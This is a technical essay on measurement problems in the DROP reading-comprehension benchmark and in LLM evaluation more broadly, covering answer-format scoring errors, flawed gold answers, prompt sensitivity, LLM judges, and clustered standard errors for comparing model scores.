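Even when software cuts off the output and extracts the answer correctly, it can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, isolated this effect by testing the scorer without a model. They took answers that DROP's official scorer marks as fully correct, rewrote them with another accepted spelling, date format or time format, and scored them again. Exact match fell from 100 to 33.3 and F1 from 100 to 77.2.

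Exact match can fall further than F1 when a reply uses a different date format. If the gold answer is "3 March 1992" and the reply is "March 3, 1992", F1 is 1 and exact match is 0, because the words are the same but in a different order. A different spelling lowers both scores.

The experiment used few pairs, and the 95% interval for the drop in F1 runs from 5 to 42 points. The experiment also tested answer formats that are uncommon in DROP. Only 1.5% of the answers in DROP's training data are dates, so even a model that always writes them the other way round would lose little overall.

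Numbers matter far more. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) puts the share of numerical answers in the original DROP test set at 61.6%, and notes that F1 on these amounts to exact match. That holds when the reply is a bare number. If the gold answer is "44" and the reply is "44 yards", the numbers agree and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but adds a one-word unit to half of its numbers. Its F1 drops by

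$$0.616 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.10$$

or 10 points, and its exact match drops by 31. A model that writes "4.3 million" where the gold answer is "4300000" gets 0 on both measures, because the two numbers differ.

Gold answers can also be faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave random samples from 15 older tests to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 250 DROP questions, they threw out 41 that were badly written or had too many acceptable answers to list, and corrected the gold answers of 6 more, so 19% of the sample was faulty. The true share may be higher, since they did not inspect questions on which all the models agreed with the gold answer.

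The DROP paper had reported far fewer problems. A second group of crowdworkers answered the validation and test questions and marked 0.7% as invalid. The standards were different, because a crowdworker can answer a question that has three reasonable answers without marking it invalid. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on numbers but only 0.62 on spans (1 is perfect).

### OpenAI's scores and the saturation of DROP

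Until July 2025, OpenAI published DROP scores for its own models alongside simple-evals, its open-source testing package. The prompts contained three examples, although OpenAI otherwise favored zero-shot prompts. Some of the scores are shown below, with MMLU (exam questions) and MATH (competition problems), which do not involve a passage, for comparison.

| Model | DROP (F1) | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
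| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.2 | 80.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.0 | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| o3, low effort | 82.3 | 92.8 | 96.9 |
| o3, default | 80.6 | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| o3, high effort | 89.8 | 93.3 | 98.1 |
| o1 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

Among the GPT-4.1 models, the smallest scores highest on DROP and the largest scores lowest, the reverse of their order on MMLU and MATH. For o3, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, more effort first lowers the DROP score by 1.7 points and then raises it by 9.2, while the other two scores barely change.

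OpenAI's footnote to the DROP column calls the test "saturated for our newer models". Vendrow and colleagues call a test saturated when people believe that models have reached a sufficient or human level and that the remaining errors come from bad questions. Scores on such tests usually level off at 90 to 95%. Most of OpenAI's models leveled off at around 80 on DROP, while the expert readers in Dua and colleagues' study scored 96.4. The two scores of about 90 show that 80 is not the ceiling. DROP had stopped ranking OpenAI's models sensibly, which is a good reason to retire it, but that does not mean the models had stopped making mistakes.

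GPT-4.1 nano's higher score than GPT-4.1 is more likely due to wording than to better reading, since nano trails far behind on almost everything else. A larger model may add units, qualifications or a second name more often, and each extra word lowers F1. The 10-point loss in the unit example is about as large as the gap between o3's default and high settings. If wording also explains that gap, high effort may have helped o3 follow the form of the demonstrations, but this is a guess.

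Flawed questions can explain a low plateau but not the reversed order. Vendrow and colleagues' sample gives a rough estimate of their effect. A perfect reader would match the original gold answers on the 203 sound questions, miss the 6 whose gold answers are wrong, and match anywhere from none to all of the 41 bad ones, for a score between 81% and 98%. Most of OpenAI's scores are near the bottom of that range or below it.

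Some errors are real reading errors, while others come from flawed questions. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. DROP also asks about the order of events, such as whether King Charles went first to Castile or to Barcelona. An average F1 score can't be used to tell a mistake like that from a correct answer in an unexpected form.

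Chance may partly explain the reversed order. The 2.8-point gap between GPT-4.1 and its nano version is too large to be luck if OpenAI scored all 9,536 validation questions, but it could be luck on a sample of 1,000, and the table does not give the number of questions. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* independently reports an F1 of 83.1 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1,000 DROP questions, close to OpenAI's 81.5. This makes a gross error in OpenAI's scoring unlikely, at least for that model, but two teams that use the same kind of word-overlap scorer will penalize the same wording.

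The rules for matching answers also differ between packages that share a prompt. Inspect Evals bases its prompts for DROP (Dua et al.) on those in OpenAI's simple-evals, but it reports accuracy, whereas OpenAI reports F1. The same replies can therefore get two different scores under the label "DROP, 3-shot".

OpenAI's table doesn't show whether the larger GPT-4.1 model misread more passages or wrote its answers in a form that scored lower. An exact-match column would help a little, because a model that loses points for extra words would have an unusually wide gap between exact match and F1. The saved answers would help much more. A person could read a hundred replies scoring below 1 from each model and count how many were wrong, or an LLM judge could check all such replies.

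## Whether prompt sensitivity lies in the model or in the scoring

A new template can lower a model's score because the model gives more wrong answers or because the scoring software rejects more correct ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, DROP scores fell sharply, mostly because the software rejected correct answers. The cause is much less clear for the gaps of 20 points or more that researchers have found between templates.

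### Two measures

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. The simplest measure is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across a set of prompt templates. A model that scores 70%, 72% and 74% under three templates has a standard deviation of 2 points.

Someone who only wants to know which model is better can ask instead whether the models keep their order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings of $K$ models under two templates:

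$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbors gives 0.8. Averaging $\rho$ over all pairs of templates gives one figure for the whole test.

Prompt sensitivity can look different depending on whether it is measured by the standard deviation of scores across templates or by changes in model ranking. A template that lowers every model's score by 10 points raises the standard deviations but doesn't change the ranking, while a trivial change to the prompt can reverse the order of two models half a point apart.

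### The case against the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most measured sensitivity is scoring error. Instruction-tuned models have trained on the same kinds of task phrased in many ways, so a reworded prompt should not lead them to wrong answers. It may still change the form of their answers, so that a model writes "Fifty years" under one template and "50 years" under another. If the gold answer is "50 years", a rigid rule such as token F1 gives "Fifty years" only 0.5, so the score changes even though both answers are correct.

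The argument also holds only if the scoring rule misses a different share of right answers under each template. A rule that missed 10% of the right answers under every template would lower the scores without making them vary.

To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used 12 templates per benchmark, written with the help of GPT-4o. They scored the models with each benchmark's usual rule and again with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the gold answer and the model's answer. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, using the same models for both kinds of scoring.

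| Test | Usual rule | Models | Correlation, usual rule | Correlation, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | likelihood | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | likelihood | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | likelihood | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | token F1 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | extracted answer, simplified | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(SimpleQA, the sixth benchmark, has no usual rule. With the judge its correlation was 0.81.)

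The scores also varied less with the judge. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% with likelihood scoring, and the standard deviation was 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but they probably meant 1.7, because twelve scores with a range of 17 points cannot have a standard deviation as small as 0.5.

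Part of the prompt sensitivity on the multiple-choice tests may come from the researchers' test design. One of their templates includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", but the software compares the probabilities of the answer options at that point, so this template should not be combined with this scoring rule.

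NarrativeQA is the only reading test in the set, and only Llama 3.1 8B and the three commercial models could take it because its texts are longer. According to the paper's table, the judge raises the average correlation between rankings of these four models from 0.59 to 0.87. A correlation of 0.59 is about what two separate swaps of neighbors in the ranking would produce, and 0.87 corresponds to less than one swap. The paper's text gives the starting figure as 0.40, which would make the improvement 0.47 instead of 0.28.

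The NarrativeQA templates differ mainly in tone. One is written as a game show, another as a court deposition, and a third as a fairy tale. All twelve include an instruction to give a short answer, use the labels "Story:", "Question:" and "Answer:", and contain no demonstrations. Stable rankings across them are therefore little evidence of how a new delimiter or set of examples would affect the rankings.

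Hua and colleagues also had three students grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. On NarrativeQA, where the model was GPT-4.1-mini, the students' majority verdict was the same for all 12 answers on 66% of the questions. On the other 34%, the majority judged the model right under some templates and wrong under others, so the scoring is probably not the only cause of prompt sensitivity.

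It is not conclusive, because twelve identical verdicts is a demanding standard. If the students' majority verdict had been wrong at random 3.4% of the time, a model whose answers never changed in quality would still have reached only

$$(1 - 0.034)^{12} \approx 66\%$$

The students found NarrativeQA the hardest test to grade. Their chance-corrected agreement on it was 0.69, compared with 0.99 on ARC-Challenge. Some of the 34% is therefore probably grading error, though nobody has measured how much.

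### Answers that change while the score stays still

A model can get different questions right under each template and still end up with the same score. The standard deviation then shows no sensitivity at all. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that counts these changes. They record whether a model answers each question correctly under each version of the prompt, and split the variance of the results into two parts:

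$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The difficulty part is large when the model gets some questions right under every prompt and others wrong under every prompt. The prompt part is large when the model's answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes. Here is an invented example with four questions and four prompts.

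| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Share correct | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.125. The difficulty part is the variance of the shares 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0, which is also 0.125. The prompt therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 0.25, and Romanou and colleagues would give this model a brittleness score of 50%. Yet the model scores 50% under every prompt, so the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts is zero.

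The two papers seem to conflict largely because the researchers measure different things. Hua and colleagues mostly test whether average scores and rankings stay the same, while Romanou and colleagues test whether individual answers do. Changes in individual answers that cancel out in the average don't matter to someone comparing models, but they do matter to a user who asks a question once.

### What Brittlebench found

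Romanou and colleagues altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests in 15 ways. They introduced typos, dropped common words, split or merged words, added personas, had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, and put five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text. They ran the tests on Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and on two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

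The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in the commercial models. As Romanou and colleagues point out, the figures depend on how harsh the alterations are, so they can be used to rank models tested with the same alterations but mean little on their own. They are also upper limits, because each prompt ran only once and any random variation between runs counts as a prompt effect. That variation can be large when a model samples its answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) ran identical prompts with five random seeds and got more than one answer in 42.3% of cases.

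LogiQA consists of logic questions about short passages, so it is the closest of the six tests to a reading test. Most of its variance came from question difficulty, while more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from the prompt.

The largest average drop without demonstrations was 21.6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt was enclosed in quotation marks. This figure, which appears in the paper's summary as "up to about 21%", is the worst result for the weakest model, and typical drops were much smaller. Paraphrasing the question lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points, which fits Hua and colleagues' finding that rewording has little effect. Typos lowered them by 7 to 9 points, but the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and no tester would write prompts like that by accident.

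The commercial models also lost points when the prompt changed. Without demonstrations, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.6% and lost 6.5 points when the prompt contained random runs of extra spaces, but no more than 0.4 from paraphrases. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, averaged 74.0% and lost 9.3 points to typos and up to 5.7 to paraphrases. The paper describes these results as a lower bound on GPT-5's performance, since more reasoning would presumably help.

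A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even between two nearly tied models, so the rank correlations are more informative. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six models gives a correlation of 0.94. Without demonstrations, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.80 and 0.91 for most alterations, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. With demonstrations, it was 0.90 or more for 12 of the 15 alterations.

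Demonstrations therefore made rankings steadier but did not reliably keep scores stable. The table shows average percent accuracy on the six tests, with and without quotation marks around the prompt.

| Model | No demonstrations, original | No demonstrations, quotation marks | Demonstrations, original | Demonstrations, quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 70.1 |
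| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 76.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | 63.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 33.1 | 10.7 |

The quotation marks lowered the scores of four of the six open models more when the prompt included examples. Qwen3 8B lost 27.3 points, well above the 21% given in the summary.

### Whether its scoring escapes the objection

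Romanou and colleagues avoided some of the weaknesses that Hua and colleagues criticize. Instead of comparing the probabilities of answer letters, they let the model reason at any length and instructed it to put its final letter inside an answer tag. The software read only the tag, so wording outside it could not lower a model's score. But a model that chose the right option and omitted the tag apparently got no credit, which is the kind of rigid rule that Hua and colleagues object to.

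Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% with demonstrations and quotation marks, well below the 20 to 25% expected from random guessing on these tests. A model that no longer understood the questions would still score at about the level of guessing, so the lower score suggests that the model often gave no answer the software could find. The demonstrations may have made this worse. The prompts used the LM Evaluation Harness's default templates, whose examples normally end in a bare letter, so a model that copied them would leave out the answer tag. That would also explain why demonstrations lowered this model's score by 10 points even with the original prompt.

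A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 is less open to the objection because it left out every question where the software failed to extract an answer. Typos, dropped words and extra spaces still lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, and from 93.0% to 90.6% when the model reasoned step by step. Missing answers could not have caused these drops. The alterations were severe, though, and reasoning reduced the drop only slightly.

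When prompts for the code-writing test HumanEval contained split words, models copied the broken words into their programs, and Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. Neither the scorer nor the model's understanding is clearly at fault in such a case. The same can happen in a reading test with span answers, where a model fails exact match if it copies a surname that a stray space has split in the passage.

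### Scoring the same answers twice

The most direct way to find scoring errors is to keep the model's outputs and change only the scorer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, did this after testing five small models on ARC-Challenge with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average measured accuracy was 14.2% with that prompt, compared with 79.6% under their other prompts. Their scorer accepted an answer only if the output, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%, so the scorer caused nearly all of the drop.

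Mehta's results suggest the same. He gave four instruction-tuned models seven tests, including BoolQ, and asked for answers in five formats. The average gap between the best and worst format was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen2.5 72B. When the prompt required JSON, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in code-block markers. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of these answers and gave Phi-4 an accuracy of 0.7%. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, although one format asked for reasoning first, so some answers were probably cut short.

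Other evidence suggests that part of the effect lies in the model. *The Format Tax*, a 2026 study, tested models that had to answer in a set format. When software blocked any token that would have broken the format, the share of valid outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The same models scored 61.5% when they could answer freely. Making more outputs valid did not raise accuracy, so the request for a format must itself have lowered it by a few points.

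Karmakar and Chatterjee found a larger effect that their rescoring does not explain. When they moved the instruction away from the text in two short-text classification tests, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models. They suggest that models may treat a sentence with no instruction beside it as text to continue, though they did not test this. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, where the item contains a question, the same move changed accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction. Reading tests also put a question after the passage, which probably limits the effect in a similar way.

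Sensitivity can also come from the prompt itself. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of the sensitivity in its tests to prompts that omit the task description or the allowed labels. Clear instructions, demonstrations and instruction tuning all reduced it. The equivalent in reading comprehension is a SQuAD 2.0 prompt without instructions for abstaining.

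### Size, instruction tuning and a first demonstration

If prompt sensitivity is partly a property of the model, some models should be less sensitive than others. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that sensitivity was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, and when the prompt included at least one example. The first example usually reduced sensitivity the most. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than models that use all of them.

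In one study, researchers measured the prompt sensitivity of 50 models using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. They hid different combinations of words in a question and its options, and used the changes in that probability to calculate how much each combination contributes. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together push the model toward the meaning "beginner". They then compared the contributions under two templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. The measure is 0 if no contribution changes and 2 if all of them reverse direction. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75.

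The measure is calculated from the model's probabilities, so a parser cannot distort it. A high value does not mean that the answer is wrong. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. The measure is still related to the model's answers to some extent, since models with lower values gave the same answer under different templates more often.

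These findings seem to contradict the delimiter study by Su and colleagues, in which a larger Llama model was not clearly steadier and extra examples did not help. Adding examples may make a model less sensitive to a template's wording, but it also introduces delimiters between the examples, which can disrupt the model's performance. Su and colleagues also reported the score gap between the best and worst of 30 delimiter characters, some very unusual, while Qin and colleagues averaged over five ordinary templates. A larger model can be steadier on average and still score badly with one odd character.

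The accuracy results on size and training are mixed as well. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and sensitivity among ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that ordinary instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity. Training on varied prompts may reduce sensitivity more. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's software for generating training data, reports that the scores of early Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points between phrasings of the same questions, and that training with 75% varied prompts roughly halved the variation. That training also taught the models to give answers in forms that a search pattern could find, so it may have worked partly by making the answers easier to score.

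### Judges have prompts too

Replacing a rigid rule with an LLM judge brings in another model and another prompt. Low variation in scores does not show that the judge is good, since a judge that accepted every answer would make every model's score perfectly stable. Hua and colleagues therefore compared their judge with student graders. The agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.98 on ARC-Challenge but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where free-text answers about stories are hard to grade and the students agreed with one another to about the same degree.

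On reading tests with short answers, a language model judge agrees with people much more closely than word matching does. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on DROP and three other reading tests, and compared the scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation with the human verdicts was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen2.5 72B. The models reasoned before answering and were often wordy, which especially hurts exact match and F1. The choice of scorer also changed the order of the models. On DROP, Gemma 2 27B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 56.0 to 50.8 on F1, but the judge put Llama ahead by 83.3 to 75.3.

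Ho and colleagues found that rewording the judge's prompt had little effect, but in other fields it has had a far larger one. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of a prompt that asked whether replies to dangerous requests were harmful. For one tested model, the measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions, though the replies were the same each time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges given two equivalent prompts preferred the same reply on only 7 or 8 of 10 questions.

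Reading tests are probably safer than tests of harmfulness, because a judge with a gold answer has little to interpret when the question is "how many yards?", while deciding whether a reply is harmful leaves much more room for interpretation. In Ho and colleagues' study, judges did well on numbers and worse on job titles. The choice of judge still matters, though. Three judges scored the original Mistral 7B's DROP answers at 59.8%, 49.4% and 40.9% accuracy. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that only 27 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

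### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Testers could settle how much of the sensitivity belongs to the model by running several templates on a reading test, saving every answer and scoring the same answers in several ways. DROP would suit this well, because people can easily check number answers and word matching scores them harshly. The templates should differ in ways that testers vary in practice, such as the labels, the delimiter and the set of demonstrations. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, already includes five templates for a translated SQuAD, though the unanswerable questions were removed.

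The tester should also run each template twice to measure how often answers change when the prompt does not. People who don't know which template produced each answer would then grade the answers to every question on which any scorer's result changed, plus those to a random sample of the other questions.

Suppose 4% of the verdicts change between two runs of the same prompt. Between two templates, 12% change according to exact match and 5% according to human graders. Of the 8 additional points under exact match, about 1 comes from the template's effect on the model's reading and about 7 come from the scoring. If the human graders had found 11% instead, most of the 8 points would come from the model. Either way, the tester should also report the average score under each template, since changes in individual answers may cancel out.

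Adding more templates makes the estimate of the prompt's effect more precise but does not correct a faulty scorer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that error from scoring methods shrinks only when the tester combines results from different methods. A tester who uses a single scoring rule may therefore try many templates and still not know whether the model or the rule caused the differences in score.

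## How large a score difference must be to mean anything

A difference of one or two points between two published DROP scores usually does not show which model reads better. The usual error bars are narrow enough to make such a difference look meaningful, but they are calculated as if DROP's questions were independent of one another, and they leave out the effect of the prompt.

### What a published error bar covers

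The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary if the tester repeated the measurement. Its size depends on what changes in the repeat. A new set of questions might be slightly easier or harder, and a new draw of demonstrations or a new template might suit the model better. A model that samples its answers adds rerun noise, because the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time.

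In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives a 95% interval for a score $S$ on $N$ questions:

$$S \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}$$

For a score of 84.8 on DROP's 9,536 validation questions, Meta's formula gives an interval of plus or minus 0.7 points. In general, the formula accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, and Meta describes the interval as a lower bound on the actual variation. On DROP, the interval also includes variation from the choice of demonstrations, because Meta drew new ones for every question. It doesn't include the effect of the template, which is the same for every question.

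Other published intervals cover even less. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 paper by Solomon Messing, surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that measured the variation due to the prompt. Some intervals count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, including those for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a command line. Its intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on its leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the software setups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

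Whether the choice of questions counts as noise depends on the purpose of the test. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one model reads better than another is normally about generalized accuracy, since few people care about the particular football games in DROP, so the choice of questions counts as noise.

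### Questions that share a passage

DROP's 9,622 test questions are based on only 588 passages, about 16 questions per passage. If a model mixes up the two teams in a football report, it may get several questions about that game wrong. Another question on the same passage therefore adds less information than a question on a new passage.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

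$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\neq j} e_{i,c}\,e_{j,c}}$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary ("naive") standard error, $n$ is the number of questions, and $e_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ about passage $c$ minus the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of questions about the same passage. A pair adds to the error if the model scored above average on both questions or below average on both, and subtracts from it if the model scored above average on one and below on the other.

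Suppose the average score is 0.8 and a passage has three questions, which form six ordered pairs. If the model gets all three wrong, the passage adds 6 × 0.64 = 3.84 to the sum. If it gets all three right, the passage adds 0.24, and if it gets two right and one wrong, the passage subtracts 0.56. When right and wrong answers don't depend on the passage, these contributions average to zero and the clustered error equals the naive one.

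Miller computed both errors, in points, from the answers of Anthropic models. RACE-H is the high-school part of RACE.

| Test | Questions | Passages | Questions per passage | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

One reason for the difference is that DROP has five times as many questions per passage. That isn't enough to explain it. If all passages had the same number of questions $m$, and the scores of two questions on the same passage had a correlation of $\rho$, the ratio would be

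$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

DROP's ratio then implies a correlation of about 0.54, and RACE-H's only about 0.09. If RACE-H had DROP's correlation, its ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.1. DROP's true correlation is probably somewhat below 0.54, because passages with unusually many questions raise the ratio.

DROP's questions may be more alike partly because many questions about a football game require the same skill, such as finding the right field goals and subtracting their lengths, while an exam passage in RACE-H may come with one question about a detail and another about the main idea. Scoring may also contribute, because a model that adds "yards" to its numbers loses points on every such question about the game. This cannot happen on RACE, where the model only chooses an option.

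The clustered error also shows that extra questions on the same passage add little precision. Miller's naive error implies a standard deviation of about 43 points for scores on single DROP questions. Scoring just one question from each of the 588 passages would therefore give an error of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.34 for all 9,622 questions. To make DROP much more precise, its makers would have to add passages.

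SQuAD, QuAC and CoQA also have several questions per passage, and Miller recommends clustering standard errors by passage for SQuAD and QuAC. When the prompt includes earlier questions and their gold answers, questions on the same passage share that history too, which might raise or lower the correlation between their scores.

### Two DROP scores from 2024

The table in OpenAI's *simple-evals* lists DROP scores of 84.8 for Llama 3.1 405B and 83.1 for Claude 3 Opus. It gives no error bars and lists the prompt for both models as "unknown". Dividing the 1.7-point gap by its standard error gives the test statistic $z$. By convention, the gap is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96, because two equally good models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time.

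The error of a difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. With Miller's naive error for both models, it is

$$\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.44^2} \approx 0.62$$

so $z$ is 1.7 / 0.62, or about 2.7, and Llama seems clearly ahead. With the clustered error, the error of the difference is 1.90 and $z$ is 0.9. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

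This comparison uses Miller's errors for Llama and Claude because Meta's interval for Llama does not allow for clustering and OpenAI's table has no interval for Claude. Miller's errors are probably a little too large for these two models. If Miller scored all 9,622 questions, a naive error of 0.44 is possible only for a score of about 76 or less. For scores of 84.8 and 83.1, the naive errors can be at most 0.37 and 0.38. Multiplying these by 3.05 to allow for clustering leads to a $z$ of just over 1, so the conclusion is the same.

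Neither calculation includes the template. Suppose that a different reasonable template would change each model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error of the difference becomes

$$\sqrt{1.34^2 + 1.34^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.36$$

and $z$ falls to 0.7.

The standard deviation of one point is an assumption, but a moderate one. In Messing's experiment on MMLU, four templates gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Meta also describes its base models, particularly the 405B version, as robust to prompt changes on MMLU. But Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points across ten formats, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, though part of that spread was due to chance.

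Using one fixed set of demonstrations would add more noise. It is unknown whether Anthropic did this, but if it did, 2 points is a plausible standard deviation from the choice of set. The table adds the sources of noise one at a time. Its last row assumes that only DROP's own questions matter, so their selection adds no noise.

| Noise included | Error of the difference | $z$ for a 1.7-point gap | Gap needed for $z$ = 1.96 |
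|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, treated as independent | 0.62 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Questions, clustered by passage | 1.90 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Clustered questions and templates | 2.36 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| Clustered questions, templates and one fixed set of demonstrations | 3.10 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Templates only | 1.41 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

The gap is not significant even in the last row, so the conclusion does not depend on how one views the questions. The scores are compatible with either model being a few points better, so they do not show that the two read equally well.

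The DROP column in OpenAI's table also compares a base model with a finished assistant, a mismatch that error bars can't correct. Llama's 84.8 is the score of the 405B base model with three demonstrations, according to the score tables in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the page for the smallest model in the family. Meta gives no DROP score for the instruction-tuned version, whose results fill the rest of Llama's row.

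Clustering also weakens a stronger-looking result from the same table, GPT-4.1 nano's 2.8-point lead over the much larger GPT-4.1. If OpenAI scored all the validation questions and they were independent, $z$ would be about 4.5, far too high for chance to explain the lead. With Miller's clustered error, $z$ is 1.5, so chance could explain it.

### Comparing two models question by question

These calculations treat the two scores as if each model had answered its own random set of questions. In fact, models tested on DROP usually answer the same ones. Models also tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and changes the difference between them much less. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question, and then the average and standard error of those differences. Miller gives the error as

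$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho_{AB}\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. The higher the correlation, the smaller the error.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Model A answers 700 of 1,000 unrelated questions correctly and model B answers 730. Questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which model is better, so the evidence lies in the questions that only one gets right. With $W_A$ such wins for A and $W_B$ for B, $z$ is approximately

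$$\frac{W_B - W_A}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}$$

| Questions that only one model gets right | Wins for A | Wins for B | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 65 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 85 | 115 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 185 | 215 | 1.5 |

Every row has the same 3-point gap, but it is statistically significant only when the models mostly agree. If the two models' right answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 408 questions, and a paired test would be no better at detecting the gap than comparing the two averages.

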